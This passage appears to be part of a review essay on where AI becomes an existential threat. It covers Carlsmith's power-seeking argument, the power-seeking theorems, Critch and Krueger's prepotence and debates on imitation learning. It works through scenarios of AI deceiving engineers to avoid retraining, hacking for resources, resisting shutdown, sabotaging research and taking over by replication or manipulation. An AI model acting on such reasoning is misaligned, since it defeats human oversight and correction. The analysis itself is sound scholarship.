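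If this is right, a threshold based only on what a system can do today is set too high, since a system able to build a superintelligence is nearly as dangerous as the superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares say their main argument holds without self-improvement, because it requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. Human engineers could bring that about slowly.

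### Would an AI want a better successor?

According to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), almost any goal would give an AI an incentive to become more capable and an incentive to keep its present goals. These incentives can conflict if becoming more capable would also change the AI's goals. Similarly, few people would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ if it also made them want to kill their families.

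In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Salib argues against the intelligence explosion. If a more capable AI with different goals would threaten people, it would threaten a less capable AI for the same reasons. Salib uses an AI's "fears" only as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would behave.

Salib argues that an AI may fail to pass its goal on to its successor, because training often produces a goal different from the one the trainer rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the AI learned to gather every key it could find. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, an AI rewarded for producing paper clips might come to value bending metal, and a successor trained on the same reward might discover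 casting and value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but it would compete with the first AI for metal. Even an exact copy could be a rival if each AI valued doing the bending itself.

The outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor. Salib considers all six possible orders. Most people can grasp the danger, a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment, so he thinks AI is by far most likely to acquire the abilities in that order too. Progress would then level off at roughly human ability, at least if it were up to the AIs, while people and AIs worked on alignment.

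Formal work gives this view some support. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) uses an economic model in which the stronger can take everything from the weaker. An AI built to make paper clips does not switch on a second AI that specialises in gaining power, because the second AI would keep all the resources. But Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating such specialists, and that it cannot align them. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that an agent's alignment can deteriorate exponentially when the agent chooses imperfectly among changes to itself.

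The best reply is that an AI able to align its successor has nothing to fear from it. Salib accepts this but argues that if alignment is easier than self-improvement, people should soon manage it too, since they can already improve AI. This assumes that alignment is about as hard for people as it is for an AI. It might be easier for an AI, which only needs to align a system slightly more capable than itself and may understand such a system better than people do. And if the AI succeeded, its successor would share its goals, which could already conflict with human ones.

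An AI could either solve or avoid the problem of making a smarter successor share its goals. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that Sable, the book's fictional AI, builds versions of itself that follow orders and are smarter only in narrow fields. An AI might also build a smarter successor despite the risk that it won't share its goals. Salib notes that developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month loses little by building a successor with a 30% chance of sharing its goals, if the developers' own replacement would have almost no chance of sharing them.

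Salib acknowledges that developers can also order AIs to do the work or do it themselves. He suggests that AIs might prevent this by secretly corrupting data and planting bugs in human research projects. This offers little reassurance, since AIs that could sabotage the world's AI laboratories undetected would already be outside human control. His argument gives good reason to doubt that AIs will automatically improve themselves once they can, but it applies to only one of the routes to superintelligence.

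### How much smarter is "much smarter"?

General intelligence has no scale comparable to chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten points to one. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss the objection that intelligence consists of many capacities, such as learning, reasoning and creativity, which may not add up to a single quantity. If one system is better at proofs and another at persuasion, which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each skill gets. Bostrom answers that speed, at least, is measurable, and that a mind that had human thoughts a trillion times faster would clearly count as superintelligent. This settles an extreme case but doesn't help to set a threshold for systems that differ from people in kind as well as speed.

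Present systems are much better at some tasks than others. Conitzer observed in November 2026 that AI was succeeding at mathematical and programming challenges and writing whole research papers, but that the writing was often poor and hard for people to follow. He also found it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently expect to stay beyond AI for long, so any particular weakness may soon disappear.

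The definition also works poorly as a warning if "every field" is taken literally. A system that surpassed everyone at hacking, biology and military planning but wrote muddled prose would not count as a superintelligence, even though its poor writing would not make it safe. MIRI expects AI to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills as it advances. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among those most convinced that superintelligence would be fatal, warn against waiting to act until AI is a little better than every human at every mental task, because by then there might be very little time left. Proposals to limit superhuman ability by rule are vague in the same way.

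Systems above the threshold also differ greatly. Conitzer distinguishes three kinds of AI that people imagine when they talk about runaway self-improvement. The first is a much stronger version of today's AI that still works mainly through computers. The second runs factories and robots but reasons in terms people can follow. The third understands the world in ways people cannot, so asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer does not know how anyone would argue for one over the others. But people might have defences against the first that would be useless against the third.

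### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the case for AI risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then identify four main "survival stories", or ways humanity could survive. In the first two, AI systems never become extremely powerful, and in the other two, they do but don't destroy humanity.

| Survival story | What keeps people safe | Claim of MIRI's that it denies | Main difficulty |
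|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | Ability does not stop at the human level | Rapid progress, and the money and talent behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | None, since MIRI wants a ban | Each developer gains by continuing while others stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no reason to destroy people | Superintelligence will have the wrong goals | Competition for resources and control |
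| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | A misaligned superintelligence would win | Small risks accumulate over time |

The view that intelligence cannot grow in the required sense is what Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau story. They reply that millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and industry could be dangerous enough, so the threshold could be lower than superintelligence. They classify Salib's view as a cultural plateau story, on the grounds that AIs might persuade people to stop AI development. They think accidents could also lead to a ban, so a safety measure that prevents a small disaster may also prevent the warning that would have stopped a larger one.

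*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* belongs under the alignment story, which requires only that the machines have no reason to destroy people. But if the first such system flew off into space and left humanity alone, companies would go back to work on one they could use. Richards and colleagues, who expect people to have chances to intervene as AI takes over industry, come closest to the oversight story. Oversight is difficult because it has to work for so long. Even an annual risk of one in a thousand leaves only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

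Humanity perishes only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is about 66%. MIRI's figure of over 90% is for a world without a strong policy response, which largely rules out the ban. The other three stories must then have less than a 10% chance between them, or about 3.5% each if they are equally likely to succeed, which requires great confidence about three separate questions. The 50% figures may also be too high, particularly for oversight, which matters only when extremely powerful systems already exist and have reason to destroy humanity.

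## The view that planning and strategic awareness make the threat

A system could fall well short of superintelligence and still take power from people, provided it was good at the right things. Carlsmith, who wrote his report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looks for the danger in systems that combine three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
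- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings.

He calls a system with all three an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). The Go program AlphaGo plans its moves, but it isn't strategically aware because it models only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not planning in his sense unless it chose that plan to advance some objective. His rough test for strategic awareness is whether a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. It must also use those predictions in its planning.

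An APS system need not be a single program. A company might automate its chief executive with one program that proposes plans, another that predicts earnings, a third that predicts whether a panel of judges would find each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the work into tasks. Together, the four programs pursue the company's long-term earnings, although none of them does so alone.

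Carlsmith deliberately includes some systems that might be too weak to threaten anyone. He writes that he has not heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for the danger, and that he doubts one exists.

### How an ordinary goal leads to power-seeking

One of Carlsmith's examples is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, A and B, but because its objectives are flawed, it sends electricity only to town A in certain storms. This could seriously harm people in town B, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when people tried to take it off the grid.

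An example with invented numbers illustrates why a system might deceive its engineers. Suppose the system chooses whichever plan leads to the fewest hours without electricity in town A over the next year. The engineers have noticed the blackouts in town B and intend to retrain the system. If it cooperates, town A can expect 40 hours without power, because it will have to share electricity with town B. If the system hides the cause of the blackouts, breaks into extra computers to forecast storms, and isn't caught, town A loses power for only 4 hours. If the engineers catch it, they replace it with a cruder program, and town A loses power for 50 hours.

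Let *q* be the probability that they catch it. The expected loss from hiding and hacking is 4(1 − *q*) + 50*q*, or 4 + 46*q* hours. That is less than 40 whenever *q* is below about 78%. The system therefore hides and hacks even if it will probably get caught, although its objective includes nothing about power or survival.

Removing any one of the three properties removes the problem. A system that doesn't plan never compares the two options. A system without strategic awareness may have a model that covers cables and weather but not engineers, so it never considers hiding from them. A system that is bad at hacking and deception will nearly always get caught. At *q* = 90%, the second plan takes 45.4 hours, and cooperation is better.

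This argument, like MIRI's, relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain intermediate goals, such as staying on and gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. These were simple systems, and nobody was trying to discourage them from taking things.

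Most people can plan and understand power, yet they do not seek to become dictators. Carlsmith argues that this reflects their circumstances as much as their characters. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because they would probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He accepts that training might produce systems that never consider seizing power. This seems to him "a delicate dance", because such a system would have to understand that power would help it and consistently ignore this.

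### How much power would it seek?

Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue it. The third, which is much stronger and is the one the argument needs, is that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Breaking into a few computers, for example, would fall far short of that. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

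The grid example leaves out such scruples. Suppose the system considers a break-in as bad as 100 hours of blackout. Hiding and hacking is then as bad as at least 104 hours of blackout, so the system prefers to cooperate, however small the chance of getting caught. The disagreement is therefore about whether training will produce scruples that are strong enough and that hold when the stakes are much higher.

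Thorstad thinks language models give some grounds for optimism. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such models understand what people mean by an instruction, but weak evidence about what a powerful system would do, because, as Thorstad points out, a system seeking to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so.

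Instrumental convergence may also predict behaviour better for some agents than for others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that the idea has some truth but little predictive value, except for agents with near-absolute power within reach, which are the agents that matter here. In the grid example, a system that behaves well while *q* is 90% may stop doing so when *q* falls to 10%, even though its objective has not changed. Carlsmith likewise expects that some systems with long-term objectives would behave well long after deployment, until seizing power was worth the risk.

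### Six premises and a forecast

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column compares the premises with events up to December 2026.

| Premise | Probability given in 2021 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | True or very nearly true |
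| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | True |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Open |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Has not happened |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Has not happened |
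| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Depends on values as well as events |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He considered all these numbers uncertain. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also treated the product as a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI, since one could happen even if some premises were false.

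Developments since 2021 have largely settled the first two premises. Carlsmith judged that year that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Developers now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the system in Conitzer's experiment trained a new language model from a single general prompt. Carlsmith's definition also requires that a system come close enough to fully automating a task that brings real power, and it is still doubtful whether today's systems do. He doubted the second premise mainly because collections of specialised programs might do the work without planning or strategic awareness. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* points to strong economic and military incentives to build agents that plan, and the agents now on sale support this view.

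If the first two premises are certain and the other numbers stay the same, the product rises to about 10%, but there is little reason to keep the other numbers the same. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to learn how to build safe systems, and capable agents arrived within about five. But people now have real agents to study decades earlier than he expected. His figures are best read as a record of which steps he found doubtful in 2021.

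### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A *policy* is a rule for choosing moves, and an *optimal* policy earns as much reward as possible. The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible sets of rewards:

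POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and E averages over possible rewards. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

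Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state with no exit, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2, since the agent must take that state's reward. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average reward when the agent can choose the larger of two such numbers.

An optimal agent that cares only about its long-run average reward would avoid shutdown under most ways of assigning rewards. Suppose it can end up in one of three final states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards for these states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With 1,000 final states and 1,000 different rewards, shutdown would be the best choice in only one of every thousand distributions.

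The theorem generalises this. Under certain conditions on the layout of the environment, if any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the one that keeps fewer. For instance, optimal Pac-Man players would usually avoid dying immediately, even with rewards quite unlike the game's score. The result is not true by definition, since in one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, the move to the more powerful state is a detour, and with random rewards it is optimal only a third of the time.

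The proof assumes an agent that always acts optimally in a finite world it can fully observe. In real tasks, much of the relevant information is hidden, and trained systems are rarely optimal. "Most" also counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards with a purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. They also had no formal account of whether agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. An agent could keep its options open by avoiding a dead end, which need not hurt anybody.

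Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that an agent need not be near-optimal to tend to seek power. It is enough for its decision-making to be *retargetable*, which roughly means that adjusting its settings can point it at many different outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. If the agent has learned one of these goals, it will probably avoid shutdown when a new situation allows it to. This setup is closer to how developers build AI, but the result still depends on simplifying assumptions, including that training produces an agent with a definite goal.

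Thorstad objects to arguments that count possibilities. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, in each of which it does something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most sets of rewards favour going there. Either developers have an easy way to make agents retire, or a sophisticated agent would recognise that Dreamland's states are much alike, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

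He also questions whether shuffled values are a realistic danger. He argues that someone who would help an old lady across the street, and would hate to rob her, was never close to having those two values swapped. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to estimate probabilities, but the comparison relies on an upbringing that reliably produces decent people, and nobody yet knows how reliably training does the same for AI. The theorem helps explain why agents with very different goals might all resist shutdown, but it doesn't establish how likely a particular trained system is to do so.

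### People could supply what the system lacks

Suppose a state security service has an AI system that excels at hacking and propaganda but makes no plans. Officers choose the targets, decide when to hide and assign each task. If a handful of officials used it to gain permanent rule over the world, the system would be essential to an existential catastrophe despite having only one of the three properties. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, was a modest precedent, since its human makers did all the strategic thinking.

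The officers and the system together have all three properties, but the threshold still fails as a test of AI systems, because someone who inspected only the software would find no planning or strategic awareness. Carlsmith classes organisations that depend centrally on people as human agents, and his estimate excludes cases in which AI empowers the wrong people. His three properties are therefore plausible requirements for AI to take power for itself, but they are not necessary for every AI-enabled catastrophe.

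The two dangers call for different defences. Police can arrest officers, colleagues can expose them, and they can direct only so many operations at once. They also usually want to survive, so they are less likely to aim for extinction than for domination. These limits don't apply to a system that does its own planning. Skilled systems that cannot plan are becoming less typical as developers add planning to their most capable models, but the case still matters for specialised tools.

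### Would a stronger agent leave people alone?

The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* accepts that a powerful AI might have goals that conflict with human ones, but denies that it would probably destroy or subjugate people. It argues that in nature, most species with different goals are indifferent to each other, as people are to plankton, and that the rest usually avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, or cooperate. For example, gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily among the monkeys.

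Greater ability need not change this, according to the essay, because it makes killing, avoidance and cooperation all easier. An AI that wanted rare orchids could build robots to find them, but locating the orchids itself and employing people to pick them might be easier.

Cooperation lasts only while the weaker side offers something that the stronger side cannot get more easily elsewhere. People protect bees partly because they have no good substitute for pollination, but a sufficiently capable AI might build better orchid-pickers than people. Horses lost most of their economic value when engines replaced them, and *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that the remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. An AI that cared about people in that way would spare them too, but making it care is part of the alignment problem.

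Avoidance is also harder when the weaker side can fight back. Jellyfish can't switch off human civilisation or build a rival to it, so a swimmer loses almost nothing by leaving them alone. People could, at least at first, switch off an AI or build a rival to it, which gives it a reason to disarm them even if it has no use for their land. The essay replies that an AI would also suffer losses if it tried to conquer people who fought back. That may deter an AI that might lose, but it gives less protection against one that could win quickly. The essay concedes that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species.

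Most pairs of species hardly compete, so the number of peaceful pairs is weak evidence of what happens when a stronger species wants the same land or energy as a weaker one. Even the friendlier outcomes may not be safe. The essay suggests that AI might domesticate people and that they might flourish, much as Bengal cats no longer have to search for food, but people who could never overrule the machines would still be permanently disempowered.

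## The view that a system qualifies once people cannot stop it

Carlsmith's three properties describe how a system works. Critch and Krueger define the danger by what a system would do to the Earth and whether anyone could prevent it. They call an AI system or technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat in a way that meets two conditions:

- **At least as impactful as humanity:** the change would be at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
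- **Unstoppable to humanity:** no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if all its members suddenly agreed that they should. Merely altering the change doesn't count as stopping it.

A "system" here means any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate or have the same maker. It could be one program or all the self-driving cars in the world.

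The second condition concerns the change a system causes, so a system could meet it and still be easy to switch off. If the flawed nuclear strike system that Richards and colleagues describe left the planet permanently uninhabitable, switching it off afterward would not undo the damage, so even that crude system would count as prepotent.

The first condition roughly matches what Open Philanthropy calls *transformative AI*. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch gave an example of AI that meets only this condition. A robot goes door to door selling solar panels so cheaply that the world stops needing fossil fuels, which changes the balance of power between countries. The robot would be transformative, but people could stop it by not answering the door.

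Critch and Krueger accept that superintelligence would plausibly be enough to threaten humanity. But to them, Bostrom's reasons for thinking it unstoppable seem to assume that the system resembles a rational agent, and they want a concept that doesn't depend on that assumption. They look for "minimum viable existential risks", specific sets of abilities that would be dangerous even without the other abilities of a superintelligence. On their paper's web page, Critch describes prepotence as a weaker property than human-level AI.

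### Three routes

Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might make a system prepotent, and they differ a good deal in how much intelligence they require.

*Technological autonomy* means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research. Critch's example is a small factory that builds more factories, invents its own materials and sends out robots to mine. The factory could also defend itself, and might have nuclear weapons aimed at people by the time they wanted to stop it. This threshold is barely lower than superintelligence, because a system that outperformed all the best scientists and engineers together would have nearly everything in Bostrom's definition except wisdom and social skill.

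*Replication speed* is a much better example of a danger that needs little intelligence. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that takes apart a large organism's cells to copy itself, killing the organism as a side effect. A virus can kill a far more intelligent host because it only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system. Similarly, AI systems that copied themselves and used up the Earth's resources faster than people could intervene would be prepotent, even if they were poor at everything else.

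Whether people can stop a program can depend on when they start and how many technicians they have. Suppose a program has copied itself onto 1,000 computers and the number doubles every day, while technicians can clean 50,000 computers a day once they start. If they start after five days, they face 32,000 infected computers and clean them all within two days. If they start one day later, they face 64,000, which grow to 78,000 after a day and 106,000 after two, even though the program is the same.

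*Social acumen* is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger point out that one man's speeches and writings did much to bring about the Holocaust. Critch imagines a system that wins office through convincing speeches, brokers deals between countries and breaks up any opposition with private threats and offers. Such a system doesn't fit the definition perfectly, since people could presumably ignore it if they all agreed to. It would be unstoppable only if people agreed to stop it but couldn't coordinate on how, or if it had already used its influence to get armies or factories that would protect it.

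Critch also mentions that AI could become unstoppable in a more ordinary way, if people come to depend on it. He thinks that if everyone decided today to give up electricity, they could probably do it, but with great difficulty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that shutting down AI built into power grids, communication networks and the financial system might disrupt civilisation.

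A strict reading of the definition excludes such a system, because people could stop it if they accepted the consequences. Critch's summary is looser and includes AI that is "very difficult" to turn off. As with loss of control, people might recover from something extremely harmful but not from something irreversible. The strict reading is therefore better for deciding what counts as an existential threat, and the looser one for setting a warning level.

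People may also fail to stop a system they could stop. The definition assumes a group that already agrees, but real groups have to meet and talk first. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that even a simple AI fault in trains or internet services could keep a government or a company board from making any decision. It cites a December 2025 incident in which an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing a regional outage of more than 13 hours.

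### From transformative to unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as a subset of transformative AI. Some prepotent AI is also *unsurvivable*, meaning that its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot live. They also call unsurvivable AI "misaligned prepotent AI", though Critch later said he preferred "unsurvivable".

| Category | What people can still do after deployment | Example |
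|---|---|---|
| Transformative | Perhaps stop or reverse the change | The solar-panel seller |
| Prepotent | Perhaps steer the change, but not stop or reverse it | A worldwide system that looks after everyone's health and education and that nobody can switch off |
| Unsurvivable | Nothing that would prevent extinction | Self-copying machines that use up what people need to live |

The health and education system shows that prepotent AI need not kill anyone. Some people would welcome it. But if people had also lost every other way of influencing the future, they would still be permanently disempowered. Critch and Krueger use extinction as their dividing line because it is easier to agree on, so their narrowest category excludes such cases.

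They also describe AI that leads to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. They call this "extinctive" AI and place it between prepotent and unsurvivable AI. But if people could have stopped the change all along, the system would fail the second condition for prepotence. The case fits better outside the prepotent category, as an example of how people may fail to stop a system even when they can.

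A deployed system can become transformative, then prepotent, then unsurvivable, only in that order, although two or all three of these changes may happen at once. Critch and Krueger treat a deployed system becoming prepotent as equivalent to the release of a prepotent system, because humanity loses control either way.

Their example involves two groups of developers. Group A deploys a powerful system that manages machine-learning projects online. It isn't prepotent, because it lacks one key ability. At about the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm that anyone can use. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent system, and a safety test of either product alone might have found nothing wrong.

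A system can come to qualify as an existential risk without changing. If a war destroyed the resources people would have used to contain the system, they might no longer be able to survive it.

### The human fragility argument

Why should a change that people cannot stop be one that kills them? Critch and Krueger answer with what they call the human fragility argument, which has four steps:

1. People can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions, while machines can operate in a much wider range.
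2. Prepotent AI would change the Earth on a global scale, and people could not stop or reverse the change.
3. Most large changes to the Earth, if they went on long enough, would push at least one of those conditions outside the range people can survive.
4. So unless someone makes an effort to keep the change within safe limits, prepotent AI will probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

The first step is clearly true. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and suitable temperature, air pressure and radiation levels. Their air and water must also be free of many poisons. Machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. The second step follows from the definition.

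The third step depends on there being many ways for people to die out. Suppose people need ten conditions to survive, and a large change to the Earth has an independent 10% chance of violating each one. The chance that all ten still hold is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so people die out in about 65% of cases. If the chance of violating each condition is only 1%, people die out in about 10% of cases. The risk therefore depends on how likely each violation is, as well as on the number of conditions.

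The danger comes more from being unable to correct mistakes than from the size of the change. The minimum change that counts as prepotent is as large as humanity's own transformation of the Earth, which people have survived. Critch makes a comparison with climate change. Warming of 0.1°C per decade would do limited harm at first but would reach 10°C after a thousand years. He thinks people could still stop climate change if everyone agreed to. If they lost control of the temperature, they would have to hope that somebody had set it correctly at the start.

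The weakest step in the argument is the inference from what most changes would do to what would probably happen. Critch and Krueger write that an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI system would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. But nobody generates AI systems arbitrarily. Engineers build airliners that fly by choosing one of the rare arrangements of parts that work, even though nearly every possible arrangement would fail. Thorstad's objection to counting possibilities applies here too.

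Critch and Krueger partly anticipate this. They say the risk depends on the range of systems developers are likely to produce, which depends on how much effort people put into safety. Their conclusion covers only a system deployed without any such effort. Few developers make no effort, so on a strict reading the argument applies to hardly any real system. It does show that people's survival would have to depend on how the system was designed, because they couldn't correct the outcome later, but Critch and Krueger leave open how hard such a design would be.

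The airliner comparison also has limits. Engineers learned to build safe aircraft partly by studying crashes, but a prepotent system would allow no second attempt, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue about superintelligence. Critch and Krueger mention the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that we should expect catastrophic failures in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. They also mention more optimistic research, which found that well-managed hazardous organisations can run for decades without an incident. Even decades of safety wouldn't be enough for prepotent AI, which would have to remain safe for as long as humanity hoped to exist.

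Good design also helps less when designers don't know what they are building. Developers who wrongly believe that people can stop their system will plan their safety measures around that belief. Group A, for instance, would have had no reason to ask what its system might do to the atmosphere. "Arbitrarily generated" is a fairer description in cases like that.

Critch concludes that people should never build prepotent AI, even to protect humanity from itself. He compares the set of survivable futures to a keyhole and warns that anyone who aims for it and misses will kill everyone. He admits that he may be confused and that making such a system safe may be easy. But even someone who thinks it is easy has reason to prefer AI that people can stop, if it offers most of the same benefits.

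### Why human-level ability may be the wrong line

If a system could be unstoppable without being generally intelligent, AI could become dangerous before it matches people at most tasks, rather than only afterwards, as is commonly assumed. In *Where are the red lines for AI?*, von Wendt (2022) asks what a global law against building dangerous AI should prohibit, and argues that the line must lie lower than that assumption implies.

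He gives three reasons for not using people as the measure. First, it encourages the mistaken belief that dangerous AI can't exist until scientists fully understand the human brain. Second, AI is already far better than people in many narrow fields, and a system superhuman at strategy and persuasion might manipulate people into a nuclear war even if it couldn't recognise an image or control a robot. Third, by the time AI matched people at everything, it would already be vastly better at some things, such as memory and speed of thought. The nuclear war example supports his case most strongly, because it is a plausible route to catastrophe that doesn't require human-level ability in every field.

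In its place von Wendt suggests seven properties that might make a system more dangerous:

- **Broadness:** it is capable in many fields, so it may behave unexpectedly in one of them.
- **Complexity:** it has many parts, such as the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which makes it hard to predict.
- **Opaqueness:** people cannot easily see how it reaches its decisions.
- **World model:** it knows a lot about the world, accurately.
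- **Strategic awareness:** it has the property that Carlsmith describes.
- **Instability:** it keeps changing after its release, for example by learning.
- **Computing power:** it has a lot of it, and may act too fast for people to correct.

He leaves out connection to the outside world on purpose, since people could add that later without changing the system.

Broadness, complexity, opaqueness and instability make a system harder to predict, while the other three properties make it more powerful. A large neural network that forecasts the weather is complex, opaque and uses a great deal of computing power, but it threatens nobody, so even the combination of those properties is not sufficient. Von Wendt doesn't claim that it is, and says it is unclear how the seven properties interact and whether any of them has an absolute threshold. Their advantage over prepotence is that developers could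 at least try to measure them before releasing a system.

### Could a broadly able system be harmless?

One reader of von Wendt's essay raised a different objection to using human-level ability as the threshold. The reader imagined an AI system trained to predict what a skilled person would do next and then do it. Such a system might solve problems as well as people in most fields and still pose no existential threat, because it would keep behaving like a person. The reader added that the system might not be stable, and that there was no good evidence either way.

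Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that training a system to imitate people accurately should steer it away from taking over the world and letting everyone die. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction, so a system that behaved this way would be a terrible imitation of a person.

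Krueger argued the opposite in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), a year before he and Critch introduced prepotence. People plan, so a good imitator has to learn something like human planning, but it probably won't learn it exactly. For example, a person might plan only a few years ahead, while the imitator learns to plan with no time limit. The imitator might then seek power for the same reasons that any long-term planner is likely to.

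Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from unlimited planning. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper doesn't first seize the world's resources to make sure the paper is good. Cohen and Hutter also consider an imitator that continues a story about a superintelligence conquering the world. A human author doesn't know how to conquer the world, so a faithful imitation would produce a story, not a workable plan.

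This argument is strong for accurate imitation of ordinary people in ordinary situations, but weaker for situations no person has faced. Nobody knows what a typical person would do with a million copies of themselves, all thinking much faster than everyone else, so there is no behaviour to imitate. The argument also depends on who is imitated, since Critch and Krueger's own example of dangerous social acumen was a human being. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that language models learn from text by every kind of person, and so may pick up malice and a desire for power.

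Developers also have reasons to go beyond imitation. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, expected that imitation would not stay competitive in the long run, because even a perfect imitator can outperform its source only in speed and consistency. Developers have since largely moved beyond it. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, say that all the leading language models are trained to earn rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from a model that only predicts. They show that this penalty can fail to prevent bad behaviour. So a harmless imitator is a good reason to deny that broad human-level ability is sufficient for an existential threat, but it is little reassurance about the models companies sell.

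### Can anyone know beforehand?

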